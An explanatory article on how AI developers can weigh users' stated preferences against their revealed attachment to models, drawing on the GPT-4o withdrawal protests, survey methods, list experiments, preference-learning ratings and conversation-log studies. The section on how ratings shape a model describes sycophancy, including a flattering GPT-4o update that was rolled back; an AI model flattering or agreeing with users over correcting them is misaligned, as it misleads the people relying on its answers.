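# Users' stated preferences and revealed attachment to AI models

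## What the conflict is and what counts as evidence

AI models are the trained systems that write the answers in services such as ChatGPT, and their developers regularly replace old models with new ones. Users tend to say they want accurate and useful answers, but some also behave as if they were attached to a particular model. A developer therefore has two kinds of evidence about what its users value, and they can support different decisions.

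Joan, an invented user, says in a survey that accuracy is what she wants most from an AI model. She talks to the same old model every night, mostly about her day. When the developer replaces it with a model that makes fewer errors, Joan is distressed and asks for the old one back, even though the new one is better by the standard she ranked first. The developer has to decide how much weight to give her survey answer against her nightly conversations and her distress. It faces that decision when it trains the next model, sets that model's conversational style, and considers permanently withdrawing a model.

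A stated preference is what a person says she values, in a survey, an instruction, a comment or a protest. A revealed preference is what her choices suggest she values, given some assumptions about how she made them. Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular model, shown by seeking it out, refusing substitutes and being distressed at losing it. Reliance is regular dependence on a model for practical help, emotional help or both.

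People can rely on a model without being attached to it. A translator may depend on one all day and feel nothing when a better one arrives. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts on X from August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from most ChatGPT users. OpenAI brought the model back within days and retired it in February 2026. Users described practical dependence in about 13% of the posts, an emotional bond in about 27%, and both in 6.3%. One user called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and said its sudden loss was a blow to that business. Another, who knew the model as Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Because posts are short, the share of users who had both kinds of tie to the model was probably higher than 6.3%.

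### Choices as evidence of what people value

The idea that choices reveal preferences comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice and to drop all reference to mental states. Some economists of the time held that people act to maximise their satisfaction. Samuelson recalled in *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970) that, when pressed to say what satisfaction was, they argued in a circle that whatever people did must have satisfied them most, or they would have done something else.

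Samuelson wanted a claim that observed purchases could contradict, so his test looks for conflicts between them. For example, a shopper spends $20 on basket A when basket B would have cost her $18. Prices then change, and on her next trip she spends $20 on basket B when basket A would have cost $18. She could have afforded the other basket each time, so no single ranking of the two fits both purchases. If her purchases never conflict in this way, an economist can describe them as following a ranking without asking her anything. With more than two goods, the test has to cover longer chains of purchases. The test only checks consistency, so a shopper can pass it while buying things that harm her.

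By this reasoning, if Joan opens an old AI model while the new one is available in the same menu at the same price, she prefers the old one. That inference holds only if she has a real alternative, knows enough about it and has reasonably stable aims.

On the simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choosing X ranks it at least as high as Y only if Y was also on offer. Much use of AI models doesn't meet this condition. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, by the count of Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, and during that time people who never chose a model from the menu used it anyway. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists such passive choice among five factors that make people's revealed preferences more likely to depart from their actual interests. People can end up in very different situations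 depending on whether a scheme requires them to opt in or to opt out, and *Behavioral Welfare Economics* asks which of the two results is their preference.

Information matters because people choose according to what they believe an option will bring. If Joan wrongly thinks that the new model has no access to her earlier conversations, her refusal to use it is evidence of that belief as much as of her taste. Complexity, limited personal experience and marketing by third parties, which Beshears and colleagues also name as factors, can affect such beliefs too. For example, a user who tried the new model for ten minutes has little experience on which to base a choice.

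Their remaining factor is choice over time. At midnight Joan wants company, and in the morning she wishes she had slept, but a log of her conversations contains only the midnight choice. Aims also change over longer periods, and becoming attached is one such change. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 people in which relationships with a chatbot generally formed gradually, through continued interaction. A choice Joan makes after six months may therefore reveal an aim she did not have when she signed up.

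*Debiasing or regularisation?* recounts that before behavioural economics became influential in the 1980s, economists generally assumed that people's preferences were complete, consistent, independent of context and visible in their choices. Behavioural research has since found that preferences can be inconsistent and depend on context in systematic ways, which is a reason to check case by case whether the assumptions hold. Choices are still useful evidence. A user who has tried every model on a menu and repeatedly picks the same one gives the developer considerable evidence of what they prefer.

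### Surveys, ratings, logs, money and protest

Surveys record what users say they want. Researchers can use them to reach people who would never complain and to ask about models that don't exist yet. But respondents give up nothing by answering, and the questions are usually about qualities in general. Joan ranked accuracy, for example, but was never asked what she wanted late at night.

Usage logs record what users chose but not why. A long conversation may mean that the user enjoyed it, or that the model kept failing at the task. It can even be unclear which model the user was talking to. Wu reports that in September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. A record of the models users selected can therefore differ from a record of the models that answered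 them, particularly in the conversations where a developer would look for attachment.

Payment is stronger evidence than talk because it costs the user money, but what it shows depends on when the user pays. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, before anyone could have formed a bond with the model. A subscription also covers the whole service, so a renewal does not show which model the user values.

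Cancelling also requires users to give something up, and it is a clearer sign of displeasure than a complaint. A decision not to cancel is harder to interpret. Lai argues that many of the people who protested in August 2025 could not easily leave because their work or study depended on ChatGPT and they thought of their companion as existing only there. Complaining was the option they had left. A developer that saw few cancellations could have wrongly concluded that these users were content.

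Ratings are partly statements and partly choices. A rater who marks one of two answers as better has chosen between them, but she has also reported a judgement to someone who asked for it, and she seldom has to live with the answer she picked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that what people say when asked for their preferences can be treated either as one more piece of behaviour or as a report by someone with privileged access to her own mind. Ratings treated as behaviour are evidence of what raters will click, while ratings treated as reports are testimony, which can be careless or mistaken.

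Public protest posts are evidence of what users say, even when they are about attachment. Users write them for an audience and, in this case, to change a company's decision. Lai warns that users may heighten their grief or outrage for effect. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the GPT-4o protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability, but the posts only partly support this. Wu analysed eight months of them and found 22,879 that gave an explicit reason for keeping the model, counting up to two reasons for each. Trust and the continuity of a relationship appeared in 37%, the model's style and the quality of its answers in 31%, users' rights in 29%, and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%. Among the sample comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one user mourns a companion and another complains that the new version struggles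 with reasoning and contradicts itself.

The protesters also selected themselves. The 61,846 posts that Wu collected came from about 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten each, and these accounts are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Posting repeatedly is a form of behavior, and it is good evidence that they wanted OpenAI to hear them. To show a revealed preference for the old model, a developer would need to see the same people choose it over the new one when both were available.

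### A gap in either direction

Joan says she wants a tool but acts attached. A user can also do the reverse, posting a farewell to a beloved model and using its successor for everything a week later. A developer that trusted the survey would underestimate Joan's attachment, and one that trusted the post would overestimate the other user's.

Both patterns can occur without a real conflict. Someone who calls a model a tool may still return to it every night out of habit, or out of practical reliance, because she has learned how to phrase her requests to it. Someone who moves to the new model after the old one is gone has not chosen between them, because only the new one was available.

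The frequency of both patterns is unknown. The protest studies are likely to miss the second, because people who have settled in with a new model have little reason to keep posting about the old one. Lai found relatively few accounts of users moving elsewhere, though one user wrote, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini", Google's rival model. In Wu's collection, 2.3% of the intelligible posts were mainly about alternatives. Neither study links people's posts to the models they used afterward.

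### Measuring a gap

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) measured both kinds of preference on social media among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants spent one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, four from high-quality sources, such as fact-checkers and science journals, and four from low-quality ones, such as conspiracy pages and highly partisan outlets. The researchers told them to react instinctively and counted their reactions as revealed preferences. To measure stated preferences, the researchers then had participants divide ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. A participant showed a gap if they engaged with a kind of low-quality post to which they gave one coin or none.

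The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. One of them recalled once liking a conspiracy post and then getting many similar ones, which happens when a system treats every click as a request for more of the same content.

The study's design limits what follows from this. The researchers kept only people who showed a gap, so the contrast in the final sample is partly a product of selection. The study also can't estimate how common gaps are from the fact that four of the 38 people who reached the test showed none, because the test was easy to meet. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so a single coin is barely below an equal share. The two tasks also differed in ways other than measuring what people said versus what they did. One was hurried and the other was not, and one tested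 what caught the eye while the other asked about an ideal.

Some evidence supports the coin rankings. In later interviews, the same people arranged 15 posts into a feed for a fictional user, and their coin rankings were closer to those feeds than to a feed ranked by engagement. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the coins reflected people's values. They argue that preferences stated after reflection are a closer proxy for true preferences than clicks are, though they concede that true preferences may be impossible to establish. The agreement between the two unhurried tasks shows that people were consistent when they had time to think, but measurement cannot settle whether their unhurried answers deserve more weight than their hurried ones.

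A developer could adapt the method by having users divide coins among accuracy, warmth and speed, then letting them choose for some weeks between models that differ in those qualities. The coin division and the choices would have to concern the same use. A user may want accuracy for her tax return and familiar company at night, in which case favoring accuracy in the survey does not conflict with choosing a familiar model for company.

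### How ratings shape a model

Developers use some of this evidence to build the next model as well as to judge the last one. Preference learning means training a model on human ratings, comparisons or choices so that it produces what people favour. In a common form, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person marks the better one. People cannot judge every answer that comes up in training, so the developer collects many of these judgments and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and scores them accordingly. The developer then repeatedly adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher.

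The reward model can be no better than the raters' judgments it learns from. If raters slightly prefer answers that praise their question or agree with their opinion, praise and agreement raise the score whether or not the answer is right, and further training produces more of both. The result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when the answer should correct or qualify what they said. Sycophancy, whatever its cause, has reached a widely used product. Wu notes that OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because its answers had become too flattering or agreeable.

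## How far to trust what users and raters say

Developers rely on what people tell them when they read surveys and when they train reward models on ratings. Suppose a user, Joan, says in a survey that accuracy matters most to her. Her answer could mislead the developer in three ways. She may know that she mainly wants company and prefer not to say so. She may sincerely believe that accuracy decides which model she likes, when something else does. Or she may never have thought about it and have picked accuracy because the form required an answer. A promise of confidentiality might lead her to admit that she wants company, but it won't help her notice what really decides which model she likes, and it can't uncover a preference she hasn't formed.

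### Hiding

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good to others or to oneself. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) looked for it in surveys of AI use. For *Underreporting of AI Use*, they asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates whether they and their peers used AI. About 60% said they used it themselves, while the figure for peers was about 90%. When the students estimated how often, their most common answer for themselves was zero to one day a week, and their median answer for peers was four to five, Alex Imas told Chicago Booth Review in *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025).

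Psychologists call this method indirect questioning. A student who is embarrassed to admit using AI can still say that other students do. Every respondent is also somebody else's peer, so if everyone were honest and well informed, the two questions should produce similar totals. In a second survey, Ling and colleagues described the gap to 98 undergraduates and asked what explained it. Most pointed to shame. Some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to finish coursework alone. Imas concludes that the true figure is closer to 90% than to 60%, but grants that nobody can be sure without records of what students did on their computers.

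Students may instead overestimate how much their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report points out that surveys about alcohol, drugs and casual sex often show the same gap, and that students in those surveys often overestimate their peers' behavior. Students also notice ChatGPT open on the laptops around them but don't notice people working without it. The second survey couldn't settle the matter because its 98 students were also guessing at other people's motives.

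The wording of the peer question is another problem. As The Hechinger Report describes it, 90% of respondents believed that the average student on campus used AI. If exactly 60% of students used it, the average student would be a user, and every respondent could truthfully say so. The figure would then be 100% even if nobody hid their own use. This objection applies less to the answers about days per week, where students placed their peers well above the most common answer for themselves. Some hiding is likely, but the 30-point gap doesn't measure how much.

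Other evidence of hiding doesn't rely on guesses about peers. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) surveyed 180 people who used such models, and 112 said they had concealed their use from someone. Researchers at Peking University checked scientific papers for signs of AI writing, and only one in 40 of the papers they suspected declared it, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). The researchers may be wrong about many of these papers, but they would have to be wrong about nearly all of them to explain a gap of that size.

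Two surveys can also disagree because they ask different things. In the San Francisco Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, economists describe worker surveys in which 35% to 40% of people used AI on the job, while the main US survey of firms put adoption at 5% to 7%. They considered whether workers were hiding their use from employers and decided that survey design explained most of the difference.

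The bias can also push answers up. Imas notes that where an employer encourages AI, staff who avoid it may overstate their use. Reports of attachment could also be biased in either direction. Joan might understate her nightly conversations to a pollster but exaggerate them on a forum where people are campaigning to save her model.

Surveys of AI companionship have so far relied on direct questions. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed US adults in May 2026 and reported in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) that 27% use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes. These purposes ranged from amusement and personal advice to companionship when lonely and romantic chat, and some are probably much easier to admit than others. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika, names stigma as a possible risk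 for both groups. Underreporting is therefore plausible. But no study appears to have measured it with indirect questions or a list experiment, so social desirability bias in answers about AI companionship is inferred from related subjects.

### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people admit to something without the researcher knowing that they, individually, have admitted it. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group reads a list of harmless statements, and the other reads the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports how many statements are true of them, but not which ones. *The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (2023), which used the method to study thoughts of separation, traces it to work by Miller in 1984.

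Joan's developer could use it on 1,000 users. Five hundred of them read three statements: "I changed my phone's wallpaper this month", "I cancelled a subscription this year" and "I used a map app last week". The other 500 also read "I would be upset to lose the AI model I use most". If the first group reports an average of 1.40 true statements and the second an average of 1.62, the estimated share of users who would be upset is

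1.62 − 1.40 = 0.22, or 22%.

The developer also asks a separate group of 500 directly whether they agree with the sensitive statement, and 12% say they do. The difference of 10 percentage points is the estimated share of users who hide their feelings when asked directly.

That estimate is much less precise than it looks, because the answers to the harmless statements add random variation. If the counts have standard deviations of 0.8 in the first group and 0.9 in the second, the standard error of the 22% is √(0.8²/500 + 0.9²/500), or about 5.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11% to 33%, which includes the 12% from the direct question, so the developer couldn't yet conclude that anyone was hiding anything. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many people. A double list experiment gives a more precise estimate from the same sample by giving everyone two lists,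 one with a sensitive statement and one without.

The subtraction works only if people count the extra statement honestly and it doesn't change how they answer the others. Answering "four" reveals that all four statements are true of the respondent, so the harmless statements should be chosen so that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) cites earlier research in which list experiments raised reports of stigmatised views but not of innocuous behaviour, which suggests that the format alone doesn't inflate the count. *Can you repeat the question?*, on respondents' experience of sensitive questions, describes the wider evidence as mixed. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) warns that remedies for the bias can fail by confusing people or by making a question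 seem more sensitive.

In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) used a list experiment to study cheating with chatbots among Vietnamese undergraduates. A study of companionship could follow the same design. Joan wouldn't have to worry about what the researcher thought of her, but her answer could still be affected by what she thought of herself. Imas says that a related technique, in which a random device disguises each person's answer, works less well when people don't want to admit the behaviour to themselves.

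### Misjudging what moves you

Joan could answer honestly and still be wrong about why she prefers one model to another. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested how well people's stated priorities match the answers they reward in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models.

The participants first scored how important different qualities of an answer were to them, from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factuality 88.7, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54.2. They then held about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Because each set of answers responded to the same message from one person, Chen and colleagues could check which features went with higher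 ratings.

Length had the strongest link to ratings, although the survey had never mentioned it. After controlling for the other measured features, the model and the position on the screen, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. The figure for relevance to the prompt was 3.69 points, and phrases expressing caution made almost no difference, although participants had given safety an average importance of 80.5. These are only associations, and longer answers may have been rated higher because they contained more. When participants later compared two answers from a single model, the figure for length fell to 1.84.

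Chen and colleagues then compared people with different priorities. If priorities guide ratings, someone who ranks factuality at the top should reward factual answers more than someone who ranks it near the bottom. The researchers measured seven qualities from the text and checked whether people gave more weight to the qualities they had ranked higher. On average, the weight rose by only 0.09 rating points for each standard deviation of stated importance, and with a p-value of 0.30, the data are compatible with no relationship.

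The text measures were too crude to show that people don't know what they want. The factuality measure counted numbers and capitalised words, and this count had almost no relationship with how factual participants found an answer. Participants did find longer answers more factual and informative, so someone who favoured a long answer may have been following her stated priority, using length as a cue.

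Chen and colleagues got a different result when they used a measure closer to what readers perceive, which was other participants' judgments of how well each model performed on each quality. People who ranked a quality higher did give higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, and the average coefficient was 0.93 instead of 0.09. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the pairs, for example by matching a priority on one quality with a model's reputation for another, the average dropped to −0.06. The participants had some insight into their own preferences, which became visible when the researchers measured qualities at the same level as people had named them.

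The 0.93 coefficient also has weaknesses. The models' reputations came only from answers that participants had picked as best, and a model with a good reputation for one quality usually had a good reputation for the others. Removing the effect of general quality reduced the coefficient to 0.29, still clearly above zero. A predictive model that ignored individual differences ordered pairs of answers correctly 65.8% of the time, and adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve its accuracy.

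Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even in later conversations, whereas their relative ranking of the seven abstract qualities didn't predict that weight. A developer deciding how long answers should be would do better to ask users about length than to infer their preference from a wish for "helpfulness". Still, knowing users' specific requests improved predictions of any one person's choices by only 0.13 percentage points.

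PRISM's age limits how well its findings apply to current models. It capped the length of the models' answers, which had a median of 57 words, and readers may feel differently about an extra paragraph when the answer already runs to two pages. The participants were also crowdworkers in short sessions with unfamiliar models. Their ratings show what people reward in a single answer, which may differ from what brings Joan back to the same model every night.

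*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, was more negative about how well people know their own preferences. It comes from a Microsoft team unconnected with Lai's study of the GPT-4o posts. The team had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 16 email scenarios and then reviewed them. The scenarios varied in urgency, the effort of replying, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in which they would rather have AI draft the reply. Afterwards they ranked the four factors by importance.

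People ranked urgency first, at 2.06 on average, and effort second, at 2.18. But in their choices, effort had a correlation of 0.597 with how strongly they preferred help in a scenario, while urgency's correlation was about zero. Urgency came up in 20.3% of the reasons people gave when choosing and in 66% of their reflections at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work. If so, people both misjudged their reasons and hid them, and we can't separate the two effects from this study.

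The team describes the result as a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. Places of 2.06 and 2.18 are nearly a tie, so participants did recognise that effort mattered. An average near zero may also hide opposite effects, and participants seemed to want help with urgent emails more when the emails were routine than when they were unusual.

Lai and colleagues then compared three rules for predicting the choices. A rule that used the stated rankings was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for one that weighted all four factors equally and 61.3% for one that used weights taken from behaviour. But the first rule turned the near tie into weights of 40% for urgency and 30% for effort, and the third took its weights from the same choices it was used to predict. The choices were also hypothetical, since nobody had to send the email. The study supports the conclusion that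 people can rank a memorable reason above a stronger one, but not Lai and colleagues' advice that developers should generally prefer usage patterns to explicit questions.

### Answering without a settled preference

People sometimes answer questions on which they have no stable opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, which suggested that many had no view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same thing happens when people rate AI answers for preference learning, and they sort ratings into four types.

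A non-attitude is a rating with no preference behind it. One PRISM participant scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. Another participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. A measurement artefact comes from a failure in the task, as when someone gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, probably because they didn't read it properly one of the times. A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if these are still forming.

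Ghafouri and colleagues would handle each type differently. They would drop or discount non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, repair the task that produces artefacts, and train on genuine preferences. To tell the types apart, they propose four tests of consistency:

- whether a rater gives the same item a similar score at another time
- whether she gives similar scores to two wordings of the same request
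- whether her choice survives a change in the order of the options
- whether her answers to different questions about the same value fit together

None of these tests can detect a rater who understands the question in an unusual way. If Joan always reads "helpful" as "comforting", she'll pass all four, and the developer will still mistake her ratings of comfort for ratings of helpfulness.

The clearest evidence that ratings are unstable comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in it that they judged to differ only in wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

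Their sorting of PRISM ratings into types is more open to dispute. They examined 44 cases in which one person scored identical answers from the same model at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 as non-attitudes. Because they picked only inconsistent cases, this count can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are. PRISM participants also rated answers in sets. A plain greeting might deserve 100 beside three broken replies but much less beside three charming ones, so some of the score differences may come from changes in the alternatives.

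### Whether to filter out inconsistent raters

A developer might remove inconsistent raters to reduce noise in the ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters in PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But such raters may hold real views that depend on context, so removing them could discard opinions along with noise.

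This objection is strong because of how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy, and calculated how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided that figure by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. The result doesn't show whether a rater contradicts herself. One PluriHarms prompt asks where the head of Goldman Sachs went to college, and another asks what personal details a school keeps about its pupils. A rater who scores them 5 and 80 has a coherent view of privacy, but the spread raises her inconsistency score, while a rater who gives 90 to everything that touches on privacy looks very consistent.

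Raters in the more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. It could equally mean that permissive people draw more distinctions within a theme. In either case, a developer that cleaned its data by keeping only the more consistent half would end up with a stricter model, so the filtering would also be a decision about values.

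The 18.6% figure may combine two separate comparisons. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues describe repeatedly drawing groups of five raters and taking each group's majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The total, 28, is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the headline figure is this sum, removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. Drawing from a random half of the raters would probably change some verdicts too, and that comparison would show how much of the effect is due to inconsistency.

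Ghafouri and colleagues concede that constructed preferences carry some information, and that a person who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. They also leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. To the suggestion that these raters were just careless, they reply that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, but one would expect the same of people whose views depend on context.

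The PRISM analysis is direct evidence that context matters. Chen and colleagues found that when the topic was controversial, participants in general gave length more weight and penalised refusals less. Because many people shared these shifts, they are unlikely to be random error.

Repeating a question within each context can help to distinguish preferences that depend on context from noise. Suppose Joan scores the same warm reply 90 at night and 40 in the morning. If she gives it 88 and 92 on later nights and 38 and 45 on later mornings, she has two steady preferences, and an average of 65 would describe neither. If her scores vary just as widely from night to night, the developer can learn little from them. It would be safer to discard a rating only if it shows a specific sign of failure, such as a high score for a reply that repeats the prompt, or erratic scores for the same answer beside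 the same alternatives. The developer can keep the remaining ratings and record the context of each.

### A procedure for asking about attachment

Joan's developer can combine these remedies to find out how many users are attached to an old model. It should begin by asking about particular acts and feelings, because "Are you attached to this model?" can embarrass people or prompt them to theorise. It could ask Joan whether she chose the old model in the past month when the new one was available, what she used it for, and how she would feel if it went away. It could then ask whether she would still want the old model if the new one did all the same tasks equally well, to separate attachment from practical reliance. Company, advice and amusement need separate questions, because a combined total can't show how many people have formed a bond.

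The wording should make every answer easy to give. A question might say that some people use AI only for tasks while others also enjoy its company, then offer both as ordinary options. *A guilt-free strategy increases self-reported non-compliance with COVID-19 preventive measures* reports that, in a Canadian survey, answer options that let people save face raised admissions of breaking official rules by about 10 percentage points. They also raised admissions of risky but permitted behaviour by about 3 points, so part of the increase may have come from the new format. The developer can check for this by giving half its sample the plain wording and by asking about a harmless habit that nobody would hide. If the new wording raises admissions of that habit as much as admissions of attachment, it is probably just encouraging people to say yes.

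Users should answer privately, on their own screen and in a form separate from the chat. The developer should tell them who will see their answers and whether it will link those answers to their account. *The Influence of Social Desirability on Sexual Behavior Surveys*, a review, reports that people answer more accurately in anonymous questionnaires they fill in themselves than in interviews or on forms that ask for their name. But it adds that anonymity alone does little, and that severe misreporting occurs even without names. For the most sensitive items, such as romantic attachment, the developer could give a large sample a list experiment and ask a separate group the direct question. It can't compare unlinked answers with usage logs, but it could ask a smaller group for permission to make that comparison, though people who agree may be less embarrassed than those who refuse.

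The developer should ask a few questions twice, with the repeats one or two weeks later and at another time of day. One repeat could be reworded, as long as the meaning stays the same. Changing "How upset would you be to lose this model?" to "How upset and lonely would you be?" would add a second question, about loneliness. An "I don't know" option lets people without a view say so. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items for each paid rater, and calculate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Few users would sit through that many repeats in a survey. With three or four, the developer can estimate how consistent answers are across the group, but it shouldn't label any one user as inconsistent.

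The last part of the survey should ask users to make trade-offs, because Joan can call both accuracy and warmth essential if she rates them separately. For her evening conversations, the developer can offer her a choice between the old model, which makes five factual errors in every hundred answers, and the new one, which makes three. It can then widen the gap until she switches, and repeat the exercise for her tax return. Some users should also compare real answers from the two models, first without the models' names and then with them. If Joan prefers the new model's answers until she learns which model wrote them, she is loyal to something other than the text of the answers, and the developer can ask her what it is. The developer can give the choices real consequences by telling users in advance that some of them will spend the following week with the model they pick.

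## Finding attachment in usage data

A developer that doubts its users' survey answers can check their usage records. The record of Joan's nightly conversations includes when she logged on, which model she picked and what she wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both searched such records for signs of emotional use. Both companies had AI models sort the conversations, because people could not read millions of them and few users would want anyone to.

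### How OpenAI searched ChatGPT conversations

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The first version of the paper, which is the source of the details here, gives the number of conversations as over 3 million, while the Media Lab's abstract gives over 4 million. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) gives nearly 40 million "interactions". This may be a count of classifications, since Phang and colleagues mention about 36 million of those.

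The team began by writing 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answers about a conversation. Five are broad and cover loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. The other 20 are specific, such as whether the user expresses affection or whether ChatGPT uses a pet name. The system ran a specific classifier only if a related broad one returned a yes, which saved computing on the many conversations with no emotional content. But this meant that it never checked for pet names in conversations that the broad classifiers missed.

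The team focused on Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation, because they expected speech to draw out more emotion than typing. Each day they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a group of "power users" and kept them there. A random sample of voice users served as a comparison. Both groups saw an 11-question pop-up survey, and 4,076 people answered. The closer analysis covered only the roughly 6,000 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English.

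Emotional use was very uneven among these 6,000 users. Most classifiers flagged fewer than 1% of most users' conversations, if any. In the top tenth, about 600 people, the classifiers flagged conversations regularly, and for a few users they flagged more than half. Phang and colleagues ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for pet names may not be the same people as the top tenth for loneliness. They also selected all 6,000 users for extreme use, so these results are a poor guide to how common emotional use is across ChatGPT.

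To follow people over time, the team selected users with at least 14 days of activity, roughly the more active half. For each user, they calculated the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier and fitted a straight line through those shares. Most lines were flat or falling. A rising line could mean that the model was making the user more attached or that the user was going through something like a divorce, and the team couldn't tell which from the logs.

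About 400 people both answered the survey and met the language requirement, so the researchers could compare their answers with their conversations. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, including the ones for affection and for seeking support. This is some evidence that the classifiers work, because the survey and the conversations are separate sources. But the comparison is between group averages, so it doesn't show how often a classifier is right about one person.

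Power users and ordinary voice users gave broadly similar survey answers, but in the logs, power users triggered some classifiers more than twice as often. This mismatch may be partly due to who answered the survey. The pop-up appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so people who talked to ChatGPT only on a phone never saw the questions.

### Shares of people and shares of conversations

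Surveys usually report much higher rates of emotional use than logs do. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults before starting the trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users had turned to general-purpose models such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

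Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports a much smaller figure, with 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 classed as affective. Anthropic uses the term for personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological motive, such as coaching, counselling or relationship advice. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

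Both sets of figures can be right, because the survey counts people and the log counts conversations. Suppose 1,000 people use AI over a year as follows.

| How often they seek emotional support | People | Such conversations each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 670 | 0 | 0 |
| A few times a year | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Weekly | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Daily | 40 | 365 | 14,600 |
| All | 1,000 | | 17,600 |

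If the same 1,000 people hold 600,000 conversations in total, mostly about work, study and recipes, the 17,600 emotional conversations are 2.9% of the total. A third of the people have sought emotional support, and the 4% who seek it daily account for 83% of the emotional conversations.

The result depends on how much people use AI for other things. If there were 200,000 conversations in total, the emotional share would be 8.8%, and a log showing 2.9% would conflict with the survey. The result also depends on how a service counts conversations, since a user who returns every night to one long thread may count as only one. The real figures also come from different populations. Kirk and colleagues asked about any AI product, while people use Claude mainly for work, and Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic roleplay.

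Anthropic's sample can't show how unevenly emotional use is spread across people. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports an average of at most 1.15 conversations per user in each emotional category and concludes that power users did not drive the results. But a sample of a small fraction of conversations would contain few repeat users either way. Suppose Anthropic had sampled one conversation in 100, and every emotional conversation came from people who had 30 of them in the two weeks sampled. The users in the sample would still average 1.15 conversations each.

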